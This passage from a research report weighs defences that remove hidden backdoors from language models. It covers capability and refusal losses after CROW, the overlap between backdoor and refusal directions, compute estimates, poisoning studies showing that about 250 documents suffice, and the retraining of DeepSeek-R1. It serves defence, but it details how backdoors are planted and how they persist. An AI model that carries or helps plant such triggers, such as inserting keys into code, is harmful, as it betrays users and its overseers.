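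After CROW, Gemma lost about a third of its score in mathematics and two fifths in following instructions. Its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points, so a defender who checked only MMLU would have missed these losses. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others, whereas a written solution requires hundreds of tokens, and one early mistake can spoil the rest.

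The KL divergence also did not track the damage, since a model can change its wording a lot and still give good answers. BD-VAX changed both models' outputs more than CROW did, yet the models' average capability went up.

### Why removing a backdoor can weaken refusals

CROW also made Gemma comply with harmful requests more often. In the two models with a refusal backdoor, the share of harmful responses rose from 7% to 42% and from 4% to 38%. Some of this increase may be a side effect of successful removal, because a refusal backdoor can make a model refuse more often in general. That explanation is less likely for the two models with a code backdoor, where the share rose from 23% to 54% in one and from 23% to 50% in the other.

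Kim and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the models' activations. They computed a backdoor direction by subtracting the average activations on ordinary inputs from the average on triggered inputs. They found refusal directions in a similar way, by comparing responses that refused harmful requests with responses that complied. They measured how closely the backdoor direction matched these refusal directions on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

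| Backdoor | Overlap with the main refusal direction: Gemma / Qwen | Overlap with four refusal directions: Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.59 |
| Inserts a key into code | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.17 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.86 |

Removing the backdoor direction also removes part of what the model uses to refuse, because the two overlap. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have almost no overlap. When Kim and colleagues edited the insult direction out of Gemma's weights, attack success fell from 100% to 5.5%, but harmful responses rose by 14 points. An edit that protected four refusal directions limited the rise to about 6 points.

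Overlap explains the damage from direct edits better than the damage from fine-tuning. On Gemma, CROW raised the share of harmful responses by 27 to 31 percentage points in the models with a code backdoor, which have the smallest overlap. In the two models with an insult backdoor, the share rose by 4 points in one and fell by 13 in the other. Fast training on 100 examples that rarely call for a refusal could weaken refusals even without any overlap.

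### What knowing the trigger saves

Comparing two nearly identical runs gives the clearest measure of how much it helps to know the trigger. Kim and colleagues repeated plain fine-tuning with the same 100 examples and settings, but inserted the known trigger into every prompt and kept the normal answers. Average attack success was 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen after plain fine-tuning, and 29% and 30% after fine-tuning with the trigger. Capability was almost the same in both runs.

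The code backdoors still worked at least 84% of the time. They activate only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code, and the general-purpose training examples probably included few requests for code. So a defender who knows the trigger word also needs to know the rest of the condition.

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, makes the protected weight edit described above. It needs the trigger to calculate the backdoor direction, so it is not an oblivious defence. It reduced average attack success to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen. Capability fell by 0.5% and 0.7% respectively, and KL divergence was 0.03 and 0.11. CROW achieved similar removal on Gemma but reduced capability by 14.8%. Much of the damage from an oblivious defence may therefore come from having to change the model broadly because the defender doesn't know where the backdoor is.

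### Tests to run besides multiple choice

A defender should run each test on the suspect model before and after treatment, and on a clean twin.

- **Refusal.** Send the model several hundred plainly harmful requests and count the harmful answers. This reveals whether treatment has weakened its safety training. Look at each practice model separately, because averages can hide large changes. BD-VAX increased harmful responses by only 1.4 points on average in Qwen, but one model's 22-point fall had cancelled out increases in four others. Test jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests. On a clean Llama 2, a strong CROW setting reduced the success of jailbreak suffixes from 63% to 29%, so that test alone could have made the treatment look like a safety improvement.
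- **Long tasks with tools.** Have the model complete jobs that take dozens of steps, such as reconciling accounts or repairing software. This reveals small errors that accumulate. If a model's chance of getting each step right falls from 99% to 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error falls from 82% to 54%. Unlearning a defensive backdoor has already cost software agents about 4 points of task success.
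- **Code.** Run the programs the model writes and check their results. This reveals lost precision that a fluent answer can hide. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so a single pair of runs can differ by about 10 points through chance. The defender should use a larger set or repeat the test.
- **Other languages.** Repeat the refusal, mathematics and instruction tests in every language that users need. This reveals skills that faded because the clean data did not exercise them. The risk is greatest when all the fine-tuning examples are in one language. Neither Das and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested for this.
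- **Output divergence.** Measure the KL divergence on ordinary prompts from each area of use. This reveals where the treatment has changed the model most, including in areas without a benchmark. People should then read a sample of the most altered answers to judge whether they are worse. A low value after untargeted fine-tuning can also mean that the treatment did very little. CROW produced a divergence of only about 0.04 in the two Qwen models with a refusal backdoor, and both backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time.

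## Estimate the cost for a frontier-scale model

There is no known test of an oblivious defence on a frontier-scale model, so a developer has to extrapolate from tests on smaller models. The computation needed to apply a defence depends mainly on how many tokens the defence trains on, and the computation for each later answer depends on how many times the model has to run. The developer can work out both with simple arithmetic, but has no similar formula for predicting how much capability the model will lose. That loss could turn out to matter more than the computation.

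### Work out the computation

The usual rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. Running a finished model takes only the first two, or 2N per token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active ones.

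Bouger and colleagues unlearned each trigger in 20 steps of 1,024 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, or about 84 million tokens. On a model with 49 billion active parameters, unlearning one trigger this way would take 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (84 × 10^6) ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 operations. This is negligible compared with a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which is five times the threshold for frontier scale.

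No real model is likely to combine 49 billion active parameters with 5 × 10^26 training operations, because it would have to train on about 1,700 trillion tokens. For comparison, *Apertus* (2025), which documents a Swiss family of open models, reports that the 70-billion-parameter version entered its last stage of pre-training after 13.4 trillion tokens.

A more realistic example is a model with 2 trillion active parameters and 42 trillion training tokens, close to the commonly used ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Its training run also takes 5 × 10^26 operations. The same 20 steps then take 1.0 × 10^21 operations, which is 40 times as many as before but still only 0.0002% of the run. Training and treatment both take 6 operations per active parameter per token, so the parameter count cancels out and the share is 84 million treatment tokens divided by 42 trillion training tokens. A defence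 therefore takes a smaller share of compute as training runs use more tokens, provided the number of tokens it needs is fixed rather than proportional to the training data.

The table applies this arithmetic to the 2-trillion-parameter example.

| Defence | Operations to apply it | Compared with the original training run | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn a defensive backdoor (20 steps) | 1.0 × 10^21 | 0.0002% | 1 |
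| Install it first, then unlearn it (70 steps) | 3.5 × 10^21 | 0.0007% | 1 |
| Damage the weights, then repair the model | 1.3–2.3 × 10^26 | 27–47% | 1 |
| Train 1,000 smoothed copies | 5 × 10^29 | 1,000 times | 1,000 |
| Vote over 100 edited prompts | none | none | 100 |

The repair row is based on the assumption that the defender needs 20–35% of the pre-training data, as Lee and colleagues did at α = 0.6 on much smaller models. It includes the cost of running the original model to produce the outputs.

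A developer who can barely afford to train one model cannot train 1,000 smoothed copies. Smoothing only the fine-tuning data would take much less compute. If each copy were fine-tuned on a billion tokens, 1,000 copies would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 2.4% of the original run. But the certificate would not cover the pre-training data, and the developer would still have to run 1,000 models for every answer.

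Partitioning the data avoids the training cost but doesn't produce a frontier-scale model. With 100 parts, each part contains about 420 billion tokens, enough at the usual ratio to train a model with 21 billion parameters. The developer gets 100 models that vote, each about a hundredth the size of the one they wanted.

A vote over 100 answers takes little setup but multiplies the computation for every use by 100. Suppose a model uses as much computation for answering over its lifetime as it did for training. The vote then raises the total from the equivalent of 2 training runs to 101. That might be acceptable for a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether to open a fraud investigation, but hardly for a chatbot.

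Checking a defence takes more compute than applying it, but still little compared with the training run. Suppose a developer plants 59 practice backdoors in copies of the example model, using 50 steps each, then treats every copy for 70 steps. This takes about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.07% of the training run. Trying ten different settings brings the total to at most 0.7%. If the developer has to train a clean twin from scratch, the compute for the whole project doubles.

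Developers could train their clean twins at a small scale instead. Hu and colleagues trained one unpoisoned model at each of their three sizes. The attack never succeeded on these models, and their ordinary capabilities matched those of the poisoned models at every stage. By the same formula, pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model on their 100 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations. A hundred such runs would take about 0.05% of the frontier run's compute, but the results would help only if losses in a small model predict losses in a large one.

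### Larger models do not need more poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adding more clean training data does not neutralize poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

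The poison worked if the trigger made a model write gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 per token as a success. The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

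The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If 250 documents still worked on a model trained on 42 trillion tokens, one training token in 100 million would be poisoned. That extrapolates the result to a model about 150 times as large as any Souly and colleagues tested, and to attacks that may be harder to teach than gibberish. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples.

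They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This may help defenders too, because installing a defensive backdoor is the same kind of training. A few hundred examples might be enough for a model of any size. Bouger and colleagues used about 200 triggered examples to unlearn each backdoor, but nobody has shown that this number stays constant as models grow.

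Clean training weakened a backdoor after the poisoning stopped. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued its pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such runs, they drew no conclusion about which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors.

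Those 1,700 steps are about 1.2% of Pythia's full training run. The same share of the frontier example's training run would take 6 × 10^24 operations, about 6,000 times as many as the 20 unlearning steps. This treatment might only weaken the backdoor rather than remove it, but it should hardly harm the model because it just continues the original training.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test for theirs. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, a gibberish backdoor persisted when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned. *Sleeper Agents* also found backdoors most persistent in its largest models. So a developer should not assume that size makes removal easier, even if it makes the computation relatively cheap.

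### Does the loss of capability grow with size?

Evidence is limited because few studies try to remove the same backdoor from models of two sizes and measure how much performance each model loses. The table lists the closest comparisons from the experiments covered so far, in MMLU points.

| Treatment | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Install eight backdoors and unlearn one, Qwen3 (Bouger and colleagues) | 1.7B: −6.5 | 8B: −5.0 |
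| CROW after CBA training, Llama 2 (Das and colleagues) | 7B: −4 | 13B: −8 |
| CROW after SFT training, Llama 2 (Das and colleagues) | 7B: −11 | 13B: −7 |

The larger Qwen model lost a little less than the smaller one. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the larger Llama lost more in one case and less in the other, and the average loss was 7.5 points at both sizes. All of these differences are much smaller than those Xu and colleagues found between similarly sized models from different families.

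These results don't support a forecast for a frontier-scale model. The widest size gap in the table is less than a factor of five, while going from 8 billion to 2 trillion parameters is a factor of 250. A developer would predict a small loss for the largest models by extrapolating from the two Qwen results, but a disastrous one by extrapolating from the first pair of Llama results.

The only removal experiment found on a model above 13 billion parameters is the replication of *Sleeper Agents* on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning sometimes removed the backdoor without badly damaging the model, but the study doesn't give a like-for-like comparison with the damage to its 8-billion-parameter model.

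The 70-billion-parameter Apertus would be a good model to test next. Its developers deliberately included 50 conversations in the pre-training data, twice each, in which a user asks a question in English followed by a made-up string and the assistant answers in German. They also planted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. They added no such examples after pre-training, so that researchers could study whether the behaviour survives. No attempt to remove the trigger is known. Anyone who tries should first check that the model learned it, because 100 exposures may be too few. Souly and colleagues' attack, which taught a different behaviour, failed with 100 documents.

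### What retraining DeepSeek-R1 cost

Two companies have retrained a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to remove a conditional behaviour. This Chinese reasoning model has 671 billion parameters and tends to avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The subject of the question works somewhat like a backdoor's trigger, and the evasive answer like the output an attacker trains the model to give.

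The search company Perplexity released its retrained version as R1 1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and then trained the model on factual answers. If each answer was about 2,000 tokens, one pass through the data would be 80 million tokens, close to the 84 million in Bouger and colleagues' unlearning runs.

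The retraining seemed to remove the censorship completely, with little loss of capability. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that, in a test with 1,000 prompts, the original model censored about 85% of sensitive queries and the retrained model censored none. Scores on the MMLU, DROP and MATH-500 benchmarks changed by a few tenths of a point. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a difference of about a third of a problem. Perplexity's *R1 1776* concludes that the retraining had no effect on core reasoning.

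Microsoft retrained the same model with about 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 safety examples. In announcing the result, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that the retrained model answered 99.3% of the prompts the original had blocked, compared with 99.1% for R1 1776. They also reported that it kept the original's reasoning ability and produced less than half as much harmful content, probably in large part because of the safety data. A developer can therefore combine removal with training that protects refusals, though this uses more of the fine-tuning budget.

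Microsoft's tests also found losses that Perplexity's had missed. Microsoft's *MAI DS R1* reports a "significant regression" by R1 1776 on a Chinese test of step-by-step mathematics. Hassan and colleagues rated R1 1776's answers as less relevant, which they attribute to a tendency to use templates. Microsoft had a rival model to promote, so its comparison calls for some caution. Still, general benchmarks would probably miss losses like these, which appeared in another language and in the quality of written answers.

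Even the removal may have been less complete than it looked. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computation, could dramatically alter a model's censorship. In particular, this undermined Perplexity's claim to have removed the censorship from its model. A defender should therefore test the exact version that users will run.

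Neither case tests an oblivious defence. Perplexity and Microsoft knew the triggers and the unwanted behaviour, so they could train directly against both and measure their success. DeepSeek had no apparent reason to hide the behaviour or make it survive retraining. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, plain fine-tuning removed far more backdoors when the data contained the trigger, so the same amount of training on unrelated text would probably have left much of the censorship in place. Despite its size, DeepSeek-R1 also took far less computation to train than a frontier model. The two cases show that developers can make a targeted change to a very large model with little measured loss, so they are better evidence for the low end of the range than for the likely cost.

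### Reasons to expect a small loss, and reasons to expect a hidden one

Larger models may have spare capacity, because more dimensions in their activations give them more room to keep unrelated behaviours apart. Changing one behaviour should therefore disturb the others less. The typical overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions and 0.8% for 16,384. If backdoors and useful skills behaved like random directions, removing a backdoor would do less damage to a larger model.

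But if a larger model also keeps the defensive backdoor and the unknown one further apart, an oblivious defence may remove fewer backdoors as well as less capability. Behaviours are not random directions, though. Kim and colleagues found a large overlap between refusals and some backdoors, and there is no clear reason for related behaviours to separate as models grow.

The small amount of computation required is a better reason for optimism. If one treatment uses 0.0002% of the compute of a training run, a developer can try hundreds and keep the one that does the least damage. Low-rank updates also save memory, but they left the backdoor almost untouched in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so they may preserve a model's skills largely because they barely change the model.

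Much of a reasoning model's skill at mathematics, programming and long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. Ordinary text contains few examples of such work, so a defender who fine-tunes on web pages gives the model little practice in it, and the skill could fade. Removal studies have not measured this loss directly. In a related failure, the comparison model in tests by Huang and colleagues could no longer use its tools after fine-tuning.

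The retraining of DeepSeek-R1 suggests a way to limit this damage. Perplexity wrote its training answers with chains of thought in the model's usual style, and Microsoft used DeepSeek-R1 itself to help write its answers. Training on text similar to the model's own should cause less forgetting, but it may also do less to remove a backdoor. If the suspect model helps write the answers and a prompt happens to contain an unknown trigger, the model would add the attacker's answer to the new training data.

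Missing training data is a separate problem. The best way to preserve a model's skill is to keep training on it, but the companies that sell or release large models seldom provide their full pre-training data, and even less often the tasks and graders they used for reinforcement learning. Anyone else has to use substitutes. The 5-point MMLU loss in Qwen3-8B, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to training on educational web text, gives some idea of how much capability a model can lose this way.

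Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. If treatment doubles a model's error rate from 1% to 2%, its mistakes on a 500-question test rise from about 5 to 10, which could easily be chance. But a company that uses the model for a million similar tasks would see 10,000 more failures. To detect the change reliably, the developer needs several thousand questions or harder tasks on which the model still often fails.

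A small average loss seems more likely than a large one when a developer can choose the data carefully. Confidence in this is low because the encouraging results come from cases where the trigger was known or the model was smaller.

### What a developer can do that a downstream user cannot

Before the model is finished, a developer can filter the training data and save intermediate checkpoints. If it later discovers poison, it can return to a checkpoint from before the model saw it. In the 5 × 10^26 example, repeating the last 10% of training would take 5 × 10^25 operations, which is still a lot of compute but a tenth of what starting again would take. Returning to a checkpoint only works if the developer can tell when the poison entered, which is unlikely when it is spread through the whole dataset and nobody knows the trigger.

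Developers can also add a defensive backdoor during training instead of afterwards. Bouger and colleagues suggest installing controlled backdoors during pre-training and removing them later. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared installing one during training with installing one afterwards. The table gives its utility scores for three kinds of attack, where higher is better.

| Attack | Installed during training: after removal | Installed afterwards: before treatment | Installed afterwards: after installation | Installed afterwards: after removal |
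|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.56 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 3.99 |
| Second | 4.45 | 4.54 | 3.61 | 3.92 |
| Third | 4.19 | 4.66 | 3.69 | 3.98 |

When the defender installed the backdoor in a finished model, scores fell by about one point on average, and removal restored less than half of that loss. The final scores were about 14% lower than before treatment. Installing the backdoor during training led to higher final scores against all three attacks, though only slightly higher against the third. These small-scale results may not carry over to a frontier-scale model, but they suggest that much of the loss comes from adding the backdoor to a finished model.

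After treatment, a developer can resume training on the original data mixture and repeat parts of the reinforcement learning to restore what the model lost. It can then rerun its private pre-release tests. The developer pays for this work only once to cover all users. If 1,000 companies each treated their own copy, they would pay for it 1,000 times between them and probably get worse results.

A downstream user who has the weights can fine-tune them, but the hardware may be too expensive. Common methods for updating every weight use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 671 billion parameters would therefore need nearly 11 terabytes, which would take about 135 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A customer who reaches the model only through a provider's service usually cannot change the weights, though some providers offer fine-tuning without giving the customer control over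 how it works. Without fine-tuning, the customer can edit prompts, compare several answers, or limit what the model is allowed to do.

This division of abilities suits a buyer who trusts the developer and worries about poisoned web pages. It helps the IRS much less, because Eve, who has the original data, the checkpoints and the cheapest ways to clean the model, also planted the backdoor. The IRS would need either an independent party with the same access to carry out the treatment, or enough money and data to treat the finished weights itself.
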